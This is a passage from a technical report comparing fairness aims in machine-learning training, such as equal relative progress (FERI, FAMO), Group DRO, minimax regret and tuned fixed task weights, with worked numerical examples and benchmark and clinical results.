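|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.5 |
| Halve both losses | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.5 |
| Subtract 0.30 from both | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 3.0 |
| Halve both excess losses | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 2.0 |

Halving both losses halves the gap between them but leaves their ratio unchanged, so it counts as progress towards equality when measured by the gap but not by the ratio. Halving the excess losses widens the gap, because the children's excess loss is larger and so falls by more.

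Worst-group training would lower the adults' loss first. If this left the children's loss unchanged, the adults' loss would fall to 0.40, and then both losses would fall together. In a shared model, however, lowering one group's loss may raise the other's. If every 0.01 reduction in the adults' loss raised the children's loss by 0.005, the two would meet at about 0.467.

FERI's groups probably started with nearly equal losses, so equal relative progress would have kept those losses nearly equal. Li and colleagues' inference from equal speed to balanced performance is therefore more reasonable than it would be for a pretrained model, which may already be much better for one group.

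Small differences in the rate of improvement add up, even when groups start with equal losses. If one group's loss falls by 0.10% per step and another's by 0.11%, the ratio of their losses changes by about 10% over 1,000 steps. Equal rates from then on would preserve the new ratio.

### Equal final error

The most direct alternative is to require the finished model to have the same loss, or the same error rate, for every group. An outsider can check this without knowing how the model was trained. This requirement would suit a speech recogniser, for instance, if every mistake is about equally bad for the user and no group's speech is inherently harder to recognise.

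Giving the worse-off group more weight can bring the groups' losses together. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) notes that, as a planner changes the weight on each group's error, moving towards the point of equal risks reduces the disparity, but moving past it can increase the disparity again.

A requirement of equal final error also has to be combined with a second goal, because it does not rule out levelling down, which makes a model worse for one group without helping another. For example, a loss of 0.60 for both groups meets the requirement just as well as a loss of 0.40 for both.

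### Worst-group training

Worst-group training avoids that problem by minimising the highest group loss:

min over θ of max over i of L_i(θ)

The average loss for any mix of the groups also cannot exceed the highest group loss. If the highest group loss is 0.30, the average will be at most 0.30 even at a hospital that treats far more children than the hospitals in the training data. This is the best argument for worst-group training when nobody knows who will use the model.

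Worst-group training often makes the final losses equal, but not always. If the adults' loss can't go below 0.50 and the children's can reach 0.30 without raising the adults' loss, making the children's loss higher would not improve the worst-group objective. On the Adult income data, *A Flexible Fairness Framework with Surrogate Loss Reweighting for Addressing Sociodemographic Disparities* (2025) found that minimising the worst group's loss made the groups' accuracies almost uniform.

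The best-known version is group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO). Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, gave an algorithm for it that takes less than 5% more or less time than ordinary training. For each training example, the algorithm:

1. multiplies the weight of the example's group by exp(η × loss), where η is a step size
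2. rescales the group weights to sum to one
3. updates the model with the example's gradient, multiplied by its group's weight.

If the adults' loss is 0.60 and the other group's is 0.40, one typical example from each group raises the adults' weight from 50% to 55%, using an illustrative η of 1. Ten such rounds would raise it to 88% if the losses did not change. The weight keeps growing as long as the adults' loss is higher, so Group DRO keeps directing training toward reducing a gap that equal rates would preserve.

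Sagawa and colleagues tested Group DRO on photographs of birds, photographs of celebrities, and pairs of sentences. The celebrity model had to tell blond hair from dark hair, and the smallest group was blond men, with 1,387 of 162,770 training photographs. After ordinary training to convergence, the model correctly classified nearly every training photograph but only 41.1% of the test photographs in its worst group. Group DRO also got 41.1%, because once every training loss is close to zero, no group is left with a higher loss for it to reduce.

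With early stopping, the worst group's test accuracy was 25.0% under ordinary training and 88.3% under Group DRO. With a strong penalty on large weights, the figures were 37.8% and 86.7%. On the bird photographs, Group DRO raised the worst group's accuracy from 60.0% to 76.9% even without these measures, but early stopping or a stronger penalty raised it further.

Sagawa and colleagues also compared Group DRO with drawing training examples equally often from each group, which amounts to minimising the same average over groups as FERI's baseline. All three methods in this comparison used tuned penalties and early stopping:

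| Worst group's test accuracy | Average over examples | Average over groups | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Celebrities | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Sentence pairs | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Equal group weights produced most of the improvement on the photographs. They slightly worsened results for the worst group on the sentences, apparently because the model fitted the rare groups too closely at the expense of the others. These mixed results make it hard to guess how much worst-group training would have added to FERI's baseline.

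Groups with equal training losses can also have unequal errors on new data. In one model that classified birds, accuracy fell by 15.4 percentage points between training and test data for the smallest group, but by only 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant chosen by tuning. With C = 1, the added term is 0.10 for a group of 100 and 0.01 for a group of 10,000. The adjustment raised the worst group's accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%. Equalising training progress would not account for this difference either, and FERI makes no such adjustment.

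### Minimax regret

As in He and colleagues' digit experiment, worst-group training can put its effort into a group whose loss is high only because its outcomes are unpredictable. Minimax regret subtracts each group's loss floor first:

min over θ of max over i of [L_i(θ) − L_i*]

*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) illustrates the difference with two groups and a model that predicts a single number for everyone. In the first group, every outcome is 0.1. In the second, half the outcomes are 0 and half are 1, so the mean is 0.5. The model can predict either 0.3 or 0.6, and the loss is the squared error.

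For the noisy group, predicting 0.3 gives a loss of (0.3² + 0.7²)/2 = 0.29, and predicting 0.6 gives (0.6² + 0.4²)/2 = 0.26. The complete results are:

| Prediction | Constant group's loss | Noisy group's loss | Highest loss | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Worst-group training yields 0.6, which improves the noisy group's loss by 0.03 and worsens the constant group's by 0.21. Minimax regret yields 0.3, because at least 0.25 of the noisy group's loss is noise that no single prediction could remove.

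The problem would remain even if any prediction were allowed. Worst-group training (group DRO) would then give 0.5, the noisy group's mean, with losses of 0.25 for the noisy group and 0.16 for the constant group. Because the noisy group's loss would still be higher, the constant group would have no influence on the prediction. Minimax regret would instead give 0.3, with a regret of 0.04 for each group. Mo, Tang and colleagues (2024) show in *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations* that group DRO for linear regression gives one group's best model if that group's irreducible error is at least as large as every other group's loss under that model.

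The case for regret is especially clear for squared error, where the loss is the squared distance between the prediction and the true expected outcome, plus the variance of the outcome. Regret subtracts the floor, which removes the variance. Hastings, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness*, prove that minimax regret minimises the worst group's distance from the truth, measured relative to the best model available for that group.

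It is less clear how much this matters for real patients. Mo and colleagues predicted the time to graft failure or death for 41,799 American kidney recipients at 100 transplant centres. On the original data, the worst centre's regret was similar for all four methods, with training on the plain average doing slightly better. Group DRO's regret grew fastest when the researchers added artificial noise to one centre's outcomes.

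Minimax regret can also lead to a strange choice. In another example by Agarwal and Zhang, one model has losses of 0.50 and 0.90 for two groups, and another has losses of 0.51 and 0.40 (taking their small constant to be 0.01). The groups' floors are 0 and 0.40, so the highest regret is 0.50 for the first model and 0.51 for the second. Minimax regret therefore selects the first, even though the second would lower one group's loss from 0.90 to 0.40 and raise the other's by only 0.01. Worst-group training selects the second, a choice Agarwal and Zhang call arguably right.

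#### Regret as a share of the possible gain

Regret is an absolute amount, so minimizing the largest regret across groups can neglect a group that has little to gain. Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, predicted the incomes of white and non-white workers in North Dakota from age alone. Using age instead of a constant prediction could reduce the loss for non-white workers by about ten times as much as for white workers. The minimax regret model achieved 82% of the possible reduction for non-white workers and −74% for white workers, whose loss was higher than with the constant prediction.

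If the possible gains are 1.0 for non-white workers and 0.1 for white workers, their regrets are 0.18 × 1.0 = 0.18 and 1.74 × 0.1 = 0.174, which are nearly equal.

Han and colleagues instead maximise the smallest share of the possible gain that any group achieves:

share = (L_0 − L) / (L_0 − L*)

This gave both groups 57%. If L_0 is the loss at the start of training, one minus this share is the current excess loss divided by the starting excess loss, so equal relative falls in excess loss would produce equal shares. This is the closest of these aims to equal progress, but it applies to the finished model and does not restrict the path training takes.

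Equal progress works best when groups differ in how predictable they are. Such differences were common in Han and colleagues' 400 comparisons of workers by race or sex across the 50 states. The two groups' possible gains were within about 25% of each other in only 27% of the comparisons. No group ends up worse off than under the baseline, provided the baseline is one of the available models. However, the method needs more data when a group's possible gain is small, because it divides by that gain.

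### Equal losses with unequal predictions

None of these aims guarantees a small demographic parity gap or equalized odds gap. Consider two groups in which half the grafts fail, and a model that flags anyone with a predicted risk above 0.5:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk if the graft failed | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Predicted risk if the graft survived | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Average loss | 0.570 | 0.570 |
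| Share of predictions that are wrong | 50% | 50% |
| AUROC | 1 | 1 |
| True positive rate | 100% | 0% |
| False positive rate | 100% | 0% |
| Share flagged | 100% | 0% |

In both groups, half the patients have a loss of −ln(0.8) = 0.223 and half have −ln(0.4) = 0.916. The model's losses, error rates and ranking quality are the same for both groups, yet it flags everyone in group A and nobody in group B. The parity gap is 1 and the equalized odds gap is 2, both the largest possible.

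This model is unrealistic because it predicts risks that are too high for group A and too low for group B, which a separate output head for each group could easily correct. But accurate risks don't solve the problem either. Suppose 50 people in group A have a true risk of 0.8 and 50 have 0.4, while 50 in group B have 0.6 and 50 have 0.2. A model that predicts every risk correctly has an expected loss of 0.587 for both groups and flags 50 people in each. It catches 40 of group A's 60 failures (67%) and 30 of group B's 40 (75%). The false positive rates are 25% and 33%. The equalized odds gap is therefore about 0.17, even though the loss and the share flagged are equal.

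Fairness software separates these requirements for the same reason. *OmniFair* (2021), a system for training models under fairness constraints, lists equal misclassification rates separately from equal false positive and false negative rates. In practice, FERI's results on race still had a large equalized odds gap, even though Li and colleagues describe the training losses as falling uniformly across groups.

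A developer who cares about flags can constrain them directly. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) writes demographic parity as one equation per group and equalized odds as two per group. Training a neural network usually requires replacing these counts of yes-or-no decisions with smooth approximations, and *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (2026) studies when minimising such a substitute solves the original problem. Equal training loss is an even less direct substitute because it includes neither the threshold nor the share flagged.

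### When each aim fits

Equal relative progress makes most sense when the groups start with similar losses and have similar floors. When their starting losses differ, it is justified in fewer cases. If the adults start at 0.60 and the children at 0.40, with floors of 0.30 and 0.20, equal relative progress also removes the same proportion of each group's loss above its floor. But if both floors are 0.20, keeping the adults' loss 50% higher than the children's serves no obvious purpose, and worst-group training or equal final error would be a better choice.

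When groups have different floors and developers can estimate them well, developers can equalize either regret, meaning avoidable loss, or the share of the possible gain that each group achieves. Equal regret is suitable when a unit of avoidable loss does the same harm in any group. Equal shares are suitable when amounts of avoidable loss are hard to compare across groups, for example because one group's records contain much less useful information.

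Unreliable floor estimates weaken both options. Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, trained models on patients with different sets of medical tests and minimised the highest excess loss. They estimated each floor by training separate models and testing them on held-out patients, then lowered each estimate by a margin to allow for uncertainty.

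Konti and colleagues gave three groups in an American health survey separate sets of features, with estimated floors of 0.323, 0.251 and 0.285. The highest excess loss was 0.278 with their method and between 0.299 and 0.373 with the alternatives. In a similar test on four heart hospitals, their method did worse, at 0.219 against 0.178 to 0.201 for the alternatives. They think unreliable floors were partly responsible. One hospital had only 123 patients, and the margin lowered its estimated floor from 0.237 to 0.027, which made its excess loss look much larger. Their method also encourages groups to share internal representations, so the floors don't explain all of the difference.

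If the floors are unknown but probably similar, worst-group training is simpler and loses little. The estimated floors were closer together in the original health survey groups, and there Group DRO on the features all groups shared had a lower worst-group loss (0.523) than Konti and colleagues' method (0.548).

Equal relative progress is useful when a fixed budget may end training at any point, because losses that start equal stay equal at every step. If training runs until the losses stop changing, every rate is zero, so equal rates no longer distinguish one final model from another. Equal final error, worst-group training and minimax regret still do, unless the network has memorised its training data. All the training losses are then near zero and every aim appears to have been met, so developers need to compare the groups on held-out data.

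## The cost to overall accuracy

Equalising progress across tasks usually makes the total improvement at each step smaller than it could be. The finished model is not necessarily less accurate, because training can run for longer, so we can infer little about final accuracy from the improvement lost at a single step alone.

### The cost of one step

Suppose two groups have equal losses and gradients (2, 0) and (0, 1). The gradients are perpendicular, so a step can help either group without affecting the other. A group's progress is again the dot product of its gradient with the update d, and every update has length 1 so that updates differ only in direction.

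Total progress is greatest when d points along the sum of the gradients, (2, 1). A step of length 1 in that direction is (0.894, 0.447), and the groups progress by 1.79 and 0.45. Equal progress requires a step along (1, 2), the direction FAMO's max-min rule would choose. A step of the same length in that direction gives each group 0.89. The total falls by 20%, from 2.24 to 1.79, while the slower group's progress doubles.

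The cost grows with the difference between the groups. If the first gradient is k times as long as the second, equalising progress multiplies the slower group's progress by k and the total by

2k / (k² + 1)

The constraint does not reduce total improvement when the two groups' gradients are equal in size. When one gradient is five times as large as the other (k = 5), the total falls by 62%, and when it is ten times as large (k = 10), the total falls by 80%. The constraint therefore reduces total improvement least when the groups already learn at similar speeds and hardly need it.

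There are compromises between the two extremes. Ban and Ji (2024), in *Fair Resource Allocation in Multi-Task Learning*, adapted a family of them from communication networks, where users share a limited capacity. Their method, FairGrad, treats a task's progress p_i as a user's transmission rate and chooses the update that maximises

Σ p_i^(1−α) / (1 − α)

At α = 1 the formula becomes Σ log p_i. An extra unit of progress is worth p_i^(−α), so at α = 2 it counts four times as much for a task that is progressing half as fast. For perpendicular gradients of lengths a_i, the best update gives each group progress proportional to a_i^(2/(1+α)). In the example, this works out as follows:

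| α | First group's progress | Second group's progress | Total | Fall in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (largest total) | 1.79 | 0.45 | 2.24 | 0% |
| 1 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 2.12 | 5% |
| 2 | 1.24 | 0.78 | 2.03 | 9% |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 1.86 | 17% |
| Infinity (equal progress) | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.79 | 20% |

The first moves towards equality reduce total progress the least. Going from α = 0 to α = 1 raises the slower group's progress by 58% and lowers the total by 5%. Going from α = 1 to full equality raises the slower group's progress by another 26% and lowers the total by a further 15% of its original value.

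If training continues until it converges, overall accuracy depends on which model it reaches. Average-loss training aims for the model with the lowest average training loss, so other methods can at most match that model on this measure. But average-loss training may converge to a worse model, or the model with the lowest training loss may overfit and do worse on new data. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether requiring equal progress lowers accuracy in practice.

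### FAMO's benchmark results

In 2023, Liu and colleagues tested FAMO on four benchmarks: photographs of rooms (NYU-v2), molecules (QM-9), street scenes (CityScapes) and celebrity faces (CelebA). They compared each multitask model with separate models for each task. The table gives the average percentage change across performance measures, where a positive number means the multitask model did worse.

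| Benchmark | Tasks | Average-loss training | Sum of log losses | FAMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NYU-v2 | 3 | 5.59 | 4.39 | −4.10 |
| QM-9 | 11 | 177.6 | 77.8 | 58.5 |
| CityScapes | 2 | 22.60 | 14.11 | 8.13 |
| CelebA | 40 | 4.15 | 7.20 | 1.21 |

The CityScapes figure for average-loss training comes from Ban and Ji because the average-loss row in Liu and colleagues' table repeats the results for the sum of log losses.

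FAMO beat average-loss training on all four benchmarks, so equalising progress improved average performance on this measure. However, the size of FAMO's lead depends on how the results are averaged. For NYU-v2, the measure averages nine numbers, five of which describe how well the model predicts the direction that surfaces face, a task on which average-loss training did poorly. Averaging within each task first changes average-loss training's result from 5.6% worse than the separate models to 0.9% better. FAMO is then 6.8% better than the separate models, so its lead over average-loss training falls from 9.7 points to 5.9.

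An average can also hide tasks that got worse. The QM-9 model predicts 11 properties of a molecule, and these are its errors on six of them:

| Property | Separate models | Average-loss training | Sum of log losses | FAMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dipole moment | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| Energy of highest occupied orbital | 60.6 | 73.6 | 149.8 | 94.0 |
| Energy of lowest unoccupied orbital | 53.9 | 89.7 | 135.7 | 95.2 |
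| Spatial extent of the electrons | 0.50 | 5.20 | 1.00 | 1.63 |
| Zero-point vibrational energy | 4.53 | 14.06 | 4.51 | 4.95 |
| Internal energy at absolute zero | 58.8 | 143.4 | 55.3 | 70.8 |

Compared with average-loss training, FAMO halved the error on internal energy and on three closely related energies. But error rose by more than a third for the dipole moment, 28% for the highest occupied orbital and 6% for the lowest unoccupied one. If these properties were groups of patients, average accuracy would have improved greatly, but predictions for three groups would have become less accurate.

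Much of FAMO's improvement in the average comes from one property, spatial extent. Average-loss training's error on it was about ten times the separate model's, which contributes 85 of the 177.6 points in average-loss training's average. Without spatial extent, the averages would be about 102 for average-loss training and 42 for FAMO.

Comparing FAMO with the sum of log losses, which ignores recent progress, shows what FAMO's changing shares add. On QM-9, the sum of logs predicted internal energy better than even the separate model, but its error on the dipole moment was twice FAMO's and more than four times the separate model's. The changing shares reduced accuracy somewhat on the energies but recovered much of what the sum of logs had lost elsewhere. They improved results by between 6 and 19 points on the four benchmarks, which is the best evidence that adjusting for progress has an effect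 that dividing by the loss does not.

The evidence would be stronger if one team had tuned every method equally. Liu and colleagues chose FAMO's decay separately for each benchmark using validation data, but took the other methods' results from an earlier paper.

Ban and Ji's experiments suggest that pushing too far towards equality can reduce average performance. They trained FairGrad with four values of α and again measured the average change from separate models:

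| α | NYU-v2 | CityScapes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.79 | 6.73 |
| 2 | −4.96 | 3.90 |
| 5 | −3.03 | 6.87 |
| 10 | −1.00 | 10.54 |

The middle setting, α = 2, was best on both datasets. Raising α to 10 made results about 4 points worse on the rooms and 7 points worse on the street scenes (CityScapes). These differences don't directly measure how much FAMO's constraint reduces accuracy, because FairGrad compares absolute rather than proportional falls in loss. On CityScapes, the loss for depth is about a tenth of the loss for labelling objects, so an equal absolute fall would be a ten times larger proportion of the depth loss. MGDA, which is at the equal-progress end of FairGrad's range, did 44% worse than separate models on CityScapes, compared with 8% worse for FAMO.

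### The case for fixed weights

Average-loss training is easy to beat when it is untuned. In 2022, two teams argued that much of the apparent advantage of specialised multitask methods came from comparing them with weak baselines.

*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) compared specialised multitask methods with training on the sum of the task losses, which is equivalent to average-loss training apart from the step size. Every method had the usual protections against overfitting: a penalty on large weights, dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) and early stopping. None of the specialised methods was clearly better than the sum on images of overlapping handwritten digits, celebrity faces or street scenes.

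Their explanation is that specialised methods partly protect against overfitting. When they removed the explicit protections on CelebA, training on the plain sum drove every task's training loss towards zero and soon led to overfitting. The specialised methods delayed overfitting, much as a penalty on large weights did. With early stopping alone, the plain sum matched them.

Kurin and colleagues also prove that MGDA can stop at any point where training on the plain sum of the losses would stop, and at others where the total loss could still fall. Their measurements on CelebA confirm that MGDA ended far from a minimum of the total loss. A method can therefore have a worse average training loss without having worse average accuracy on new data.

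Reinforcement learning gives the clearest sign of a weak baseline. On ten simulated robot tasks, Liu and colleagues report a 49% success rate for average-loss training and 83% for FAMO. Kurin and colleagues had already improved this baseline on the same tasks by rescaling the rewards, storing more past experience and penalising large weights, after which it performed as well as the specialised methods they tested. They did not test FAMO, which appeared a year later, but at least some of its 34-point lead probably comes from the weak baseline.

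Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, compared tuned fixed weights with specialised multitask methods. In their main experiment, they trained 54 models to translate English into both French and Chinese, using nine mixtures of the two languages and six learning rates, and drew a trade-off curve from the best results. Five specialised methods, including GradNorm and MGDA, all matched this curve but never beat it. In most runs the methods' weights barely changed during training, so they behaved much like fixed weights that nobody had chosen deliberately.

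The result for Romanian is more relevant to small patient groups. Xin and colleagues had about 610,000 English–Romanian sentence pairs and 41 million English–French ones. A fixed mixture of roughly 30% Romanian and 70% French did best on new text in both languages. The specialised methods gave the languages nearly equal weight and did worse, apparently because the model overfitted the Romanian data. Giving a small group more weight can therefore reduce accuracy for that group as well as average accuracy.

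Xin and colleagues also found that ordinary settings mattered more than the choice of method. On CelebA, different papers reported error rates from 8.7% to 10.0% for fixed weights. In Xin and colleagues' own tests, fixed weights and MGDA differed by only 0.3 percentage points. In translation, changing which few learning rates were tried caused six to seven times as much variation as changing the random seed. Error bars from repeated runs, like those in Liu and colleagues' appendix, do not include the variation from learning rates.

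The two teams disagree about whether the weights need tuning. Kurin and colleagues found equal weights sufficient on CityScapes. Xin and colleagues found that most of the best trade-offs on the same dataset gave the labelling task less than 20% of the weight, because its loss was much larger. Demographic groups normally share one type of loss, so differences in scale should be a smaller problem and equal weights are a more reasonable starting point.

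### Balanced models that fixed weights miss

For convex losses, fixed weights can reach every Pareto-optimal model, so no specialised method can improve on well-chosen weights. The losses of neural networks are not convex, so fixed weights may be unable to reach some of their Pareto-optimal models.

Suppose three specialist models each have a loss of 0.20 on one task and 0.80 on the other two, with a different best task for each. A fourth model has a loss of 0.65 on every task. It is Pareto-optimal because each specialist does worse on two tasks, but minimizing a weighted sum of the losses never selects it. For any fixed weights that sum to one, the three specialists' weighted losses average 0.60, so at least one specialist has a lower weighted loss than the fourth model's 0.65.

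Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, prove that such gaps occur in a linear neural network with one shared layer and a separate head for each task. If the shared layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, all tasks can reach their lowest losses together. With fewer units, the tasks compete. Hu and colleagues analyse the two extremes of this case, a single shared unit and one unit fewer than the number of tasks.

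In both cases the achievable results form several curved surfaces. Balanced models can lie in the valleys where these surfaces meet, and no weighted sum of the losses is minimized there. With a single unit, fixed weights can reach every Pareto-optimal model if the signs of some tasks' best predictions can be reversed so that no two tasks are negatively correlated. If the best predictions point in random directions, this quickly becomes less likely as the number of tasks grows.

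Hu and colleagues tested the theory by using one shared unit to predict three of a robot's torques. They tried 100,000 sets of fixed task weights. The resulting models tended to be good at only one or two tasks, while MGDA and a variant of it produced more balanced models.

With only two tasks, the sign condition always holds, because reversing the sign of one prediction makes a negative correlation positive. In this setting, fixed weights can therefore reach every trade-off between two groups, such as adults and children, but may miss some among four racial groups. These conclusions about groups are only suggestive, because the theory assumes that every task has the same inputs, whereas demographic groups consist of different people.

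Hu and colleagues also propose a remedy, choosing at random between several models for each prediction. In the example, using each specialist a third of the time gives an expected loss of 0.60 on every task, lower than the balanced model's 0.65. Random choice would be hard to defend in a hospital, where two identical patients could get different predictions.

Hu and colleagues do not dispute Xin and colleagues' experiments, and they conclude that the convex theory cannot explain why fixed weights work so well in large networks. The experiments are probably the better guide for practitioners, since networks for real problems usually have far more than one shared unit.

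### Comparisons from 2025

More recent experiments include FAMO itself. Yang, Ikemura and colleagues (2025), in *AutoScale*, compared it with equal weights, FairGrad and the best of 20 sets of fixed weights. They used NYU-v2, a three-task version of CityScapes, and NuScenes, a large driving dataset on which the model detects objects and maps the road. The figures are again average percentage changes from separate models, with lower values better:

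| Method | NYU-v2 | CityScapes | NuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.97 | 10.62 | 1.14 |
| Best of 20 sets of fixed weights | −6.73 | −1.42 | −0.44 |
| FAMO | −1.73 | −0.92 | 2.87 |
| FairGrad | −6.35 | 0.65 | 0.67 |

Tuned fixed weights had the best average on all three datasets. On NYU-v2 they beat FAMO by 5 points but FairGrad by only 0.4. Reporting the best of 20 runs somewhat favours tuned weights, so their smaller leads may be luck. Equal weights did much worse than FAMO on CityScapes, so these results support Xin and colleagues' case for tuned weights more than Kurin and colleagues' case for equal ones.

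On NuScenes, FAMO performed worse on average than even equal weights. Its road maps were about 3% better by the standard measure, but its object detection was 8% worse.

Yang and colleagues also looked for signs during training that a set of fixed weights would work well. The best sets produced gradients of similar size across tasks and fairly even cumulative progress. The fall in loss from one step to the next, which FAMO tries to equalise, was a much weaker predictor. Step-by-step progress may be too noisy to show which task needs more weight.

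The AutoScale method spends the first fifth of training choosing task weights and then keeps them fixed. Its best version did better than FAMO on NYU-v2 and NuScenes and slightly worse on CityScapes. On all three, it came within 1.4 points of the results from searched weights.

Another approach is to weight tasks by how well they perform instead of how fast they improve. *Revisiting Fairness in Multitask Learning* (2025) gives more weight to tasks that have fallen furthest behind their separate models. Besides the average change, it reports how much the change varies between tasks, given here as a standard deviation:

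| Method | NYU-v2 average | NYU-v2 spread | CityScapes average | CityScapes spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | 5.59 | 16.1 | 22.60 | 28.3 |
| FAMO | −4.10 | 8.6 | 8.13 | 8.6 |
| Weighting by performance | −6.50 | 7.2 | −0.54 | 1.2 |

FAMO made performance more even than average-loss training did and also improved the average. Weighting tasks by performance improved both further, reducing the average change on QM-9 from FAMO's 58.5 to 33.6. The figures for the other methods come from earlier papers, so unequal tuning may again explain part of the difference. But in the 2026 robotics framework, a rule based on success rates also beat FAMO. For even performance, measuring performance directly seems more promising than measuring how fast it improves.

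### Accuracy in clinical prediction

Benchmarks of photographs and molecules provide little evidence about trade-offs between patients. In their transplant experiments, Li and colleagues found that each group's AUROC stayed close to the baseline's, but they compared FERI with only one alternative.

Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, ran a much broader comparison but did not include equal rates of improvement. They used hospital records to predict deaths, long stays and readmissions, and grouped patients by age, sex, and race and ethnicity. The largest dataset covered 212,140 patients, and two intensive care datasets added about 52,000 more.

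The study's baseline was ordinary training on all patients, weighted equally. The alternatives were separate models for each group, equal sampling from each group, choosing the final model by its worst group's result, and five versions of worst-group training. With few exceptions, none of these improved on the baseline, either overall or for individual groups.

The exceptions mostly concerned calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match actual frequencies. In predictions of death in hospital, equal sampling reduced the calibration error for Black patients from 0.0065 to 0.0030. Training separate models improved calibration for the two youngest age groups. Neither change generally improved the ranking of patients.

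Worst-group training did the most damage when the groups were defined by age, lowering the AUROC and raising the loss, particularly for younger patients. Differences in death rates probably explain this. In the largest dataset, 0.69% of patients aged 18 to 29 died in hospital, compared with 4.08% of those aged 75 to 89. A model that predicted its age group's death rate for every patient would have a loss of 0.041 for the youngest group and 0.171 for the oldest. Worst-group training would therefore concentrate on the oldest patients even if the model predicted equally well for everyone. The version that subtracts this baseline loss did the least harm.

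Equal sampling, which is close to the group average that FERI uses as its baseline, did not generally help in Pfohl and colleagues' tests. FERI's baseline may therefore already be less accurate than one that counts every patient equally. Mo and colleagues' later results for kidney recipients are consistent with this, since the plain average also performed well there.

Pfohl and colleagues conclude that helping a poorly served group may require more data from that group or more informative measurements. Reweighting can change which errors a model makes, but it adds no information to the records.

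### Tuning and computation

Even when two methods reach the same accuracy, one may take far more computing time. Fixed weights add little computation to a training run, but choosing them can take many runs. A single training run on NuScenes took 156 hours, so Yang and colleagues' search over 20 sets of weights would take 3,120 hours. FAMO needs only one run once its settings are known, and each step took 1% to 2% longer than with fixed weights.

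Methods that calculate every task's gradient take longer per step. FairGrad took between 2.4 and 3.3 times as long as fixed weights in Yang and colleagues' tests. On CelebA, Kurin and colleagues found that PCGrad, which removes the conflicting parts of task gradients, was about 35 times slower than adding up the losses.

The extra computation could also be used to train a larger model. In Xin and colleagues' translation experiments, calculating separate gradients slowed training from about 12 steps a second to 5. With fixed task weights, a network with 187 million parameters instead of 120 million trained at a similar speed to the slower method and improved the trade-off for both languages.

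Searching for fixed weights is much easier for a few demographic groups than for 40 tasks. With two groups, there is only one number to choose. In steps of 10%, with at least 10% for each group, there are nine possible mixtures for two groups and 84 for four. FAMO and FERI also need tuning, as FERI's separate settings for each attribute show. In the two-group experiments on age and gender, a developer could probably have searched the fixed weights with about the same effort, and would also have seen how much accuracy each group gained or lost at every setting.

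## Holding back the group that learns faster

Losing some average accuracy can be fair if it helps a group that learns more slowly. But when that group can't improve any further, holding the faster group back helps neither group.

### When one group reaches its floor

Suppose groups A and B both start with a loss of 0.693. The best available model could reduce A's loss to 0.30 but B's only to 0.55, perhaps because B's records lack an important test. Each group has its own output head, and A's head can improve without affecting B.

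If both losses must fall by the same percentage at every step, they stay equal and both stop at 0.55, the lowest B can reach. By then A has made only 36% of its possible improvement. A's patients would therefore get much less informative predictions than the model could give them, with a typical probability of about 0.58 for the actual outcome instead of the 0.74 or so that corresponds to a loss of 0.30.

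Allowing a small gap between the rates lets A keep improving after B has stopped, but more slowly. If A may improve by 0.1 percentage points more per step than B, A's loss can fall from 0.55 to 0.30 in about 600 steps after B stops.

Equal rates in excess loss avoid the problem, provided the developer knows both floors. After a 90% fall in excess loss, A's loss is about 0.34 and B's is about 0.56, and both can keep approaching their floors. But a mistake about B's floor also affects A. If the developer puts B's floor at 0.50 instead of 0.55, B will seem to have 26% of its excess loss left when it stops improving. Strictly equal rates would then stop A with 26% of its own excess loss left, at about 0.40, which is 0.10 above its floor.

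### The max-min update also stops

The max-min rule is usually more lenient than strict equality, but in this example it also stops training. Once B's gradient is zero, no small step improves B, so the slowest group's rate of improvement cannot rise above zero. Any movement would add to the penalty on step length without raising that rate, so the optimal step is zero.

The shortest weighted average of the log-loss gradients gives the same result. Let the first number in each gradient correspond to A's head and the second to B's. If A's gradient is (1, 0) and B's is (0, 0), weighting A's gradient by z gives the average (z, 0), which is shortest when z is zero. A's head therefore gets no update, even though updating it would not change any prediction for B.

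A slows down well before B reaches its floor. If B's gradient is (0, 0.01), the update is about (0.0001, 0.01), and A improves about 5,000 times more slowly than it would with equal shares.

### Why FAMO keeps going

Liu and colleagues only approximate the max-min step in FAMO, and here the approximation protects A. A's softmax share never reaches zero, so its head keeps improving, and decay limits how far the share can fall.

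The size of the slowdown depends on the strength of the decay. Suppose both losses are at 0.55, B has stopped, and A would improve by 0.1% per step with equal shares. If A's rate is proportional to its share, the shares settle at these points:

| Decay | A's share | A's improvement per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (FAMO's default) | 40% | 0.081% |
| 0.000001 (FERI's setting for age and gender) | 3% | 0.006% |

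With the default decay, A loses about a fifth of its speed. With FERI's decay, it loses 94%, and at that rate A would need about 10,000 steps to get from 0.55 to 0.30. The real slowdown would be somewhat smaller, because the logits take time to settle and A's group weight rises as its loss falls. But FERI's printed procedure takes only one step per epoch, so a slowdown close to 94% would nearly stop A from improving.

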